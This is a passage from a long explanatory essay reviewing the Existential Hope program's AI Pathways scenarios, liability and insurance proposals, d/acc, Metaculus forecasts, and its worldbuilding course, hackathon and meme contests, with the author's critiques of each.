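Liability could change the incentives. Suppose a company's AI makes a harmful mistake once in every 1,000 actions, and paying a person to check each action and catch the mistakes costs $10 per action. If a mistake costs the company $1,000, skipping the checks costs an average of $1 per action, so the company drops them. If the law makes the company compensate everyone it harms, raising the cost of a mistake to $50,000, skipping the checks costs $50 per action and the company keeps them. But if the AI improves until it makes one mistake in 10,000 actions, that cost falls to $5 and the company drops the checks even with this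 liability.

So liability keeps people in charge only while agents are unreliable. That may be fine for ordinary work but not for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it has, and after the worst catastrophes there might be no courts left to sue in. Erkers's proposal is better than liability alone because an insurer can refuse to cover a dangerous system before anyone uses it. Labenz liked the proposal and had made a very small investment in a company trying to insure AI. But he pointed out that AI developers can go without insurance, so the government might have to require it.

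In the Future of Life Institute's May 2026 podcast interview *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre argued for liability combined with limits on access, guardrails outside the AI itself and international cooperation, rather than relying on the market to choose tools. This is the best reply to the economic objection, because he accepts that the pressure exists and proposes rules strong enough to resist it. His plan also needs broad agreement, since one powerful country that refused could restart the race for everyone.

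Aguirre's case doesn't depend on tools being as useful as agents. When Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the Clearer Thinking podcast, asked whether it is possible to make a safe superintelligence, Aguirre answered, "I hope so, but I fear maybe not." If that fear is justified, avoiding the danger is worth giving up some of the benefits of AGI.

Timing was the hardest part for Labenz, because AI companies are racing to have AI do their research and he couldn't see how the slower plan would be ready before they succeed. He had asked an executive coach who works with people at these companies whether any developer would ever stop because it couldn't continue responsibly, and the coach said no. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's own positive road map, addresses this problem more directly. It starts in a world much like the one in the project's AI 2027 scenario and describes the best course of action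 from there.

Duettmann and Erkers asked for criticism of the Tool AI scenario. In *Tools or Agents?*, an episode of The Existential Hope Podcast released on August 22, 2025, they had Aguirre "stress test" its incentives, trade-offs and plausibility, as Erkers put it on the forum. But Aguirre had contributed to the scenario and now runs FLI, so someone who expects agents to win would have tested it harder.

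### Defense first

Buterin introduced d/acc in *My techno-optimism*, an essay from late 2023. He believes that delaying technology usually does great harm but that AI requires unusual care. In *d/acc* (2025), he recalls his concern that superintelligent AI could doom humanity or permanently disempower it. He proposes speeding up technologies that are more useful for defense than for attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. Decentralization fits with this because people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful authority.

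Petrini and Erkers tried to show what this would look like in daily life. Communities in their scenario have microgrids, local systems of solar panels and batteries that stay connected to the main grid and earn money by storing cheap power and selling it when prices rise. In a blackout, they disconnect immediately and keep supplying electricity. Container farms and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture and guarantee a minimum supply of food. Scientists divide their careers among universities, open-source projects, businesses and prediction markets that test their claims, so no single institution controls their prospects. Governance relies on bottom-up coordination, with infrastructure that protects privacy.

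The forum reader thought that several of these examples would cost too much. Batteries are currently far too expensive to store several days of power. Compressed air and pumped water are cheaper, but only on a large scale. Container farms that grow food under artificial light are very inefficient. Small nuclear reactors might suit isolated parts of Alaska, where people have to ship in diesel, but would struggle to compete with ordinary power plants. The reader also expected most scientists to prefer to specialize.

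A household that uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day, for example, needs 90 kilowatt-hours of battery storage to get through three days without power. It might use 10 of those every evening to avoid peak prices, but the other 80 would sit idle nearly all year and earn nothing. This makes it hard for the scenario's microgrids to both make money and provide days of backup. Electric cars offer a way around this, because their owners have already paid for a large battery to drive. The reader liked that idea and agreed with Petrini and Erkers that the best projects sell services to the grid instead of trying to leave it.

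Petrini and Erkers admit that d/acc could lead to "resilience inequality", in which rich communities buy backup systems that last for days while poorer regions stay vulnerable. This inequality follows from the cost of the systems and is awkward for a philosophy presented as democratic. Public money could help, but a government would have to raise and allocate it. Greaves's objection to general preparation also applies. Microgrids would help after a storm or a cyberattack but do little to stop an AI that had escaped human control.

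### Spreading power without spreading danger

Decentralizing AI could also give more people dangerous abilities. The Centre for Future Generations notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit the concentration of power but need strong defenses against misuse. Labenz worried about what would happen if everyone had an AI that would help make a biological weapon. If a billion people had one, and only one in ten million wanted to use it that way, defenders would have to stop all 100 attackers.

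Labenz suggested that a superhuman AI for biological defense could be part of the answer. Such an AI might design a vaccine within days, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute it. Defenses in place before an attack, such as air filters, avoid this delay. That supports Buterin's case for building them first, provided that actually happens.

Buterin doesn't claim this would be enough. According to Bitcoinist, he wrote that with superintelligence possibly as little as five years away, "we can't just accelerate the good". He also wants to slow down the bad, starting with legal liability. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large-scale AI hardware would stop working unless three international bodies approved it every week. They could only approve all of it or none, so no country could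 exempt its own machines.

This takes the danger seriously, but a switch that can turn off most of the world's AI is hardly decentralized. Buterin's design limits what any one body can do with the switch, but the switch is still needed. Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture had criticized him for starting with an ideology and then trying to make it compatible with other goals, and Buterin discussed this criticism in *On idea-driven ideas* (2025). Petrini and Erkers did something similar in AI Pathways. They started with two approaches and asked what success would look like, so their scenarios can't show that either approach is better than one they left out.

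### Combining the two paths

The two pathways can often be combined easily. For example, an AI that only designs vaccines would fit in both. Erkers discussed how to combine them in the Future of Life Institute's interview *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)*, released on September 26, 2025. The institute's summary presents both as alternatives to the race toward AGI.

The two scenarios' approaches to enforcement are harder to combine. Aguirre's limits on computing power need a strong regulator, the kind of authority d/acc is meant to avoid. Open models make the conflict worse, because anyone who downloads a capable general model can write a short program that lets it act, look at the results and act again. A developer therefore can't give such a model away and also guarantee that it will remain a tool. A combined path would probably have to share narrow systems freely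 and restrict access to the most general ones.

The project's home page suggests that policymakers consider how their proposals would need to adapt to different futures. Liability is a good example. Strict liability would help keep AI a tool, but it could also ruin the small open-source projects that d/acc depends on. A law designed for both scenarios might exempt developers of narrow systems and reserve the heaviest penalties for developers of general, autonomous systems.

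### The questions on Metaculus

Foresight also worked with Metaculus, a forecasting platform, to turn milestones from both scenarios into questions anyone can forecast. Metaculus had ties to the project through Aguirre, who co-founded it, and its chief executive, Deger Turan, who contributed to the d/acc scenario. Metaculus and FLI had earlier run a separate project, also called AI Pathways, that had four scenarios for 2030 and was meant to help US policymakers.

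Eight people shared a $5,000 prize for the best comments on the new questions. The competition ended in November 2025, but the questions are open until 2030.

These forecasts are the easiest part of the project to check against events. If a scenario requires a certain milestone, and forecasters correctly give that milestone a 5% chance, the scenario has at most a 5% chance. But the questions close five years before the scenarios end, and the prize rewarded good comments rather than accurate forecasts. It would be more useful to ask how likely each milestone is if governments make AI insurance compulsory and if they don't. The difference would show how much forecasters think Erkers's favored route would help.

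## The worldbuilding course, contests and workshops

Petrini and Erkers wrote the AI Pathways scenarios themselves, with advice from experts, but the program's workshops, course and contests ask other people to imagine a good future. Most of these projects use worldbuilding, which means designing a detailed, internally consistent picture of a future society. In Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*, a podcast interview with the winners of an early contest, the program said it uses this method because it hopes a detailed scenario will prompt people to ask what they can do now to bring it about.

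### Six futures in one day

People at Existential Hope Day in February 2023 wrote six short scenarios together. Duettmann and Erkers (2023) explained in *Existential Hope Day 2023* that they wanted a clearer idea of what positive futures might look like and why people had neglected the subject.

In "Good Singularity", technology advances at an "optimum rate" and always in line with human values. Everyone receives a basic income, and a "true truth system" keeps society transparent and accountable. The participants listed checkable signs of progress to look for after ten years, including fewer wars and higher approval ratings for Congress, but they didn't explain how anyone had aligned the technology with human values or who decides what counts as true.

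In "Flying Cows", unlimited clean energy powers electric bicycles that can travel hundreds of miles and even fly. Riders follow paths above the countryside among drone birds and animals, which gives healthy old people a new way to experience nature. The participants named climate change and corporate control of AI as the main obstacles to this future, but did not say how people overcame them.

A day is too short to work out a route to any of these worlds, so the scenarios are more useful as a record of what the participants wanted. Three of the six include cheap or clean energy, and three include better education.

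### Institutions for transformative AI

A year later, on February 5 and 6, 2024, Foresight and FLI brought 61 people, including mentors and judges, to Salesforce Tower in San Francisco for a more practical task, designing institutions for "transformative AI". *Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon* (Erkers, 2024) defines this as AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

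The participants first listed 36 goals for such AI and looked at which institutions were already working on them. Each person had three votes for the most pressing group of goals. Global governance and cooperation received 40 votes, safe and ethical development 31, and human potential and agency 26. Teams then chose nine institutions to design, criticized one another's plans and built a first prototype, such as a policy draft or a survey.

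First prize, worth $10,000, went to the Flourishing Foundation, which would measure and certify whether AI products improve people's well-being. Technology companies often judge a product by "engagement", roughly how much attention it captures, and the team wanted to give them a better measure. But a company that earns money from attention has little reason to adopt one unless customers or regulators insist. The team seems to have seen this problem. According to *Designing Governance for Transformative AI* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2024), the team argued that using AI within today's economic structures won't necessarily make people better off.

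Two runners-up received $5,000 each. The Global Deliberation Coordinator would gather a representative sample of the world's population to deliberate on questions such as AI and climate change, on behalf of governments, companies and international organizations. Customers would promise to pay for the service before it existed. This is close to Tang's citizens' assembly on a much larger scale, but there is no world legislature that could turn the results into law, as Taiwan's could.

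The other runner-up, the Transformative Simulations Research Institute, would use war games and role-playing to study how people and governments might react to transformative AI. Of the three winning proposals, it dealt most directly with what could go wrong.

The judges, who included Aguirre, Peterson and a member of Anthropic's technical staff, scored projects on expected impact, feasibility and the quality of the prototype. Those criteria favor projects a team can demonstrate in two days, and a draft measure of well-being is much easier to demonstrate than an international agreement. Global governance had come first in the vote, but the team preparing a world convention on transformative AI did not win a prize. Neither did a team that wanted a standard process for evaluating AI systems before launch.

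In May 2024 Duettmann and Erkers wrote that all three winners were "currently being incubated into real-world institutions". The $20,000 in prizes could pay for a website and some early research, but hardly for an institution's staff, so the proposals needed other funding.

Some of the people are easier to trace. Deger Turan spoke at Existential Hope Day and took part in the hackathon before he contributed to the d/acc scenario. Moorhouse was also at the hackathon and became one of the Existential Hope fellows, whom Foresight Institute supports for a year. The workshops may have done as much to build a network as to produce plans.

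### Earlier contests with more powerful AI

FLI had tried worldbuilding before Foresight did. Its 2022 contest offered up to $100,000 for plausible and appealing futures that included "strong artificial intelligence", according to Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*. An early Foresight contest was set in 2045. The third-place world, FloraTech, relied on a network of AI agents with specialized skills and firm ethical constraints, as its creators described in another episode of *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*.

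In the winning world, Cities of Orare, AI-powered prediction markets called Orare help people pool what they know. People in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price gives a rough probability. Suppose a city wants to know whether a new tram line would shorten journeys. One market might forecast an average trip of 24 minutes if the city builds the line, and another 30 minutes if it doesn't. AI traders could make such markets cheap enough to use for thousands of small decisions.

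The tram may not account for the six-minute difference, however. If traders expect the city to build the line only when it can also afford to repair its roads, the first forecast includes the benefit of better roads. The markets also can't show whether shorter journeys are worth a noisier street. Before a city could rely on prediction markets, somebody would have to deal with both problems and persuade voters to accept the results.

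### The 2025 course

Foresight and FLI made the current course for beginners. It is free and self-paced, and runs on Udemy, an online course website. Erkers, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elte, said it was "probably not breaking new conceptual ground" for readers who already knew about AI risk. She wanted to reach more people, especially those outside technical fields, and invited experienced readers to contribute their own worlds.

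When Foresight Institute asked for volunteers to test the course in its newsletter *Hope Drop #34*, it estimated that the course would take three to ten hours. The program now advertises it as an hour and a half long. Twelve guests give lectures, including Korinek on jobs, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner on who decides AI's future, and the historian and novelist Ada Palmer on storytelling.

The written exercises are in Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet*, which has 30 questions in five modules. Students begin with one thing that gives them hope, explain why it matters to them, and turn it into a one-sentence vision. Someone who is hopeful about cheap solar power, for example, might write "to give every village reliable electricity so that its clinic never has to close."

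In the second module, students choose a technology that would help. They describe the problem it solves, how AI strengthens it and one way it changes life in 2035. They also say who drives its development and what unintended consequences follow. The solar enthusiast would have to decide whether a government, a company or the villages own the panels, which affects who benefits.

The third module is the shortest. Students list three to five values and describe one governance mechanism that upholds at least two of them. This is very little work on the subject the hackathon's participants considered most pressing. A village council that owns the panels might serve both fairness and independence, but students don't have to say what happens when the two conflict.

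The fourth module uses backcasting, which means working backward from a chosen future to the steps that would lead to it. Students summarize their vision, then say what happened in 2030 and 2033 and what marked success in 2035. They also name an obstacle, an alternative path and something people could do today, and criticize anything in the plan that is too idealistic. This is the best part of the course, and it comes close to the mental contrasting that Oettingen recommends. But because the milestones run forward from 2030, students can write a pleasant history that ends at their vision without asking what the vision requires. Starting with 2033 and asking what had to be true just before would make that harder.

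In the last module, students combine their work into a finished world with two technologies, a new or reformed institution, a sector that AI has changed and a major crisis that people overcame. They then criticize their work again, looking for whatever was too easy. They can submit the result to the World Gallery, anonymously if they like.

### A world from the gallery

The gallery on the program's contest page, *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, quotes the opening lines of one entry, *The Dawn of the Living Council*. The entry begins in a 2035 where centralized corporate technology networks have failed and advanced open-source AI has replaced them. The lines are specific about the technology and who has lost power, which covers much of the second module.

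The fourth module is difficult because the story opens after the corporate networks have failed. Some of the richest companies in the world have to lose their position in less than ten years, and what happens next depends on the cause. If courts break the companies up, their data centers and engineers will still exist under new owners. If the companies go bankrupt, somebody else has to pay to train new models. Companies have paid for most of the strongest open models so far, so a collapse that made room for open-source AI could also cut off the supply of new open models.

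A milestone such as "in 2030, twenty governments funded a shared computing center for open models" would fill the gap and let a reader ask whether it was likely, unlike "in 2030, people turned away from big technology companies." Either answer fits the worksheet, which has one blank for each year and no question about causes.

### What the starting point leaves out

All students start from the same version of 2035. AI is still a tool, "powerful, but under human direction", and speeds up progress in fields such as medicine and energy. But automation has deeply disrupted knowledge work, and measures such as a universal basic income haven't kept up. Many people are being left behind, and access to the benefits of AI is unequal. Students can add whatever values, technologies and institutions they like, as long as they keep to these constraints.

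This is a sensible place for beginners to start. Students need no technical knowledge to work out how a town will pay for its schools after its office workers lose their jobs, and they can't avoid the problem by inventing a superintelligence that solves it. The premise is also less optimistic than most of the 2023 scenarios, because it includes people whose lives AI has made worse.

Existential Hope's worksheet assumes that people keep control of AI until 2035 but gives no reason for this premise. Students don't have to explain what stopped companies from turning their tools into agents. Perhaps the program wanted a future that newcomers could influence, and the premise also matches the path Aguirre has argued for.

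Students can bring the danger back by making an escaped AI the crisis in their final world. The second module also lets them choose between "Tool AI" and "Replacement AI", which is odd in a world where AI is supposed to be a tool. A better solution would be to add a question to the backcasting exercise about what stopped the leading companies from building AGI before 2030, so that students notice if their world has no explanation for it.

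Robert Lempert, of the research organization RAND, gives a guest lecture on preparing for unknown futures. He is known for methods that test policies against many possible futures to find a policy that does tolerably well in most of them. The course's exercises take nearly the opposite approach, since students build one future in detail and cover other paths in a single answer.

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of how the course affects its students. One person who had finished the first section commented on Erkers's announcement, *We made a course about AI, the future & hope*, that creating a vision "felt really empowering". The comment is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the student did anything differently afterward. Foresight could test the course cheaply by making half of a group of applicants wait six months and then comparing what the two groups had done, such as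 joining an organization or applying for a job in AI policy.

### The AI Futures Challenge

In 2026 the program turned the course's final exercise into a contest, the AI Futures Challenge. It offered $5,000 for the best world and $1,000 each for visuals, transformative technology, inspiring vision, transformed sector and institution. Anyone aged 16 or over who had completed the course could enter, alone or in a team, and could use AI tools. The contest closed on June 30, and the program planned to announce the winners in mid-July.

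Each world had to meet four criteria. It had to be imaginative. It had to be ambitious, but close enough to the present that a reader "could trace a path there". Its technology, society, daily life and conflicts had to fit together, and it had to be hopeful without seeming naive.

Coherence is a poor guide to whether a future is likely. Suppose a world depends on five developments, each with a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance of all five is about 17%, and a sixth would reduce it to 12%, even if it made the story more convincing. Worldbuilding rewards this kind of detail, so a winning entry could be one of the least likely. This matters mainly if people use the worlds to decide what to expect, rather than what they want.

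The program also gave no separate prize for the best backcast or the best self-critique. The five smaller prizes reward parts of the imagined future, but the steps toward that future and the objections to it would do more to help someone act. A $1,000 prize for the most convincing path from 2026 to 2035 would have cost no more than the prize for visuals.

The organizers promised on the contest page to show all submissions in the World Gallery, which also holds worlds from the course. The gallery has ten pages with eight worlds on the first, so it probably contains between 73 and 80. At least one is a test submission, labeled as such in its title. Even if all the others came from the contest, it would have drawn far fewer entries than the program's newsletter has subscribers. But writing a world takes far more effort than subscribing, and a few good worlds could be more valuable than many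 careless ones.

### The Meme Prize

The Meme Prize takes much less effort to enter. In *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize*, posted in September 2025, Foresight complained that the best-known shorthand for the future is mostly dystopian, such as *1984*, *Black Mirror* and "p(doom)" (the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe). It wanted equally catchy ideas about clean energy, the end of infectious disease and global cooperation. The $10,000 would go to the best meme with a "scientifically grounded, positive vision of the future". Crawford was one of the judges.

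Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were skeptical. One doubted that any such competition had more than a 5% chance of producing a meme nearly as strong as "p(doom)" or *1984*. Others worried that paying $10,000 for a meme would look bad, or suggested dividing the money among the best 20. The first objection is the most serious. *1984* is a whole novel, and "p(doom)" spread because it was useful in arguments people were already having. A hopeful phrase would probably need to be useful in a similar way.

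The program ran the prize again in 2026, with a deadline of November 1. According to Existential Hope, entries could be images, videos under two minutes or short written pieces such as infographics. The criteria were clarity and appeal, optimism and accuracy, creativity, and "meme potential". Program staff would choose the finalists, and the Foresight community would vote for a winner in mid-November. The program's website lists the prize alongside the course, AI Pathways and a project called Hyper-Entities.

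Treating optimism and accuracy as one criterion is risky, because the more optimistic entry can be the less accurate one. Entrants only have to show a future that is "possible", and a two-minute video can make a very unlikely future look as real as a probable one. The voters also already like Foresight's ideas, whereas a successful meme has to reach people who don't.

The Meme Prize is easier to evaluate than the course. Entrants have to post their work publicly and can't pay to promote it, so the program could count how often strangers share each entry and compare the winner with the other finalists. The prize could also show whether hopeful memes about technology can compete with the gloomy facts that led to the most sharing in the climate experiment.
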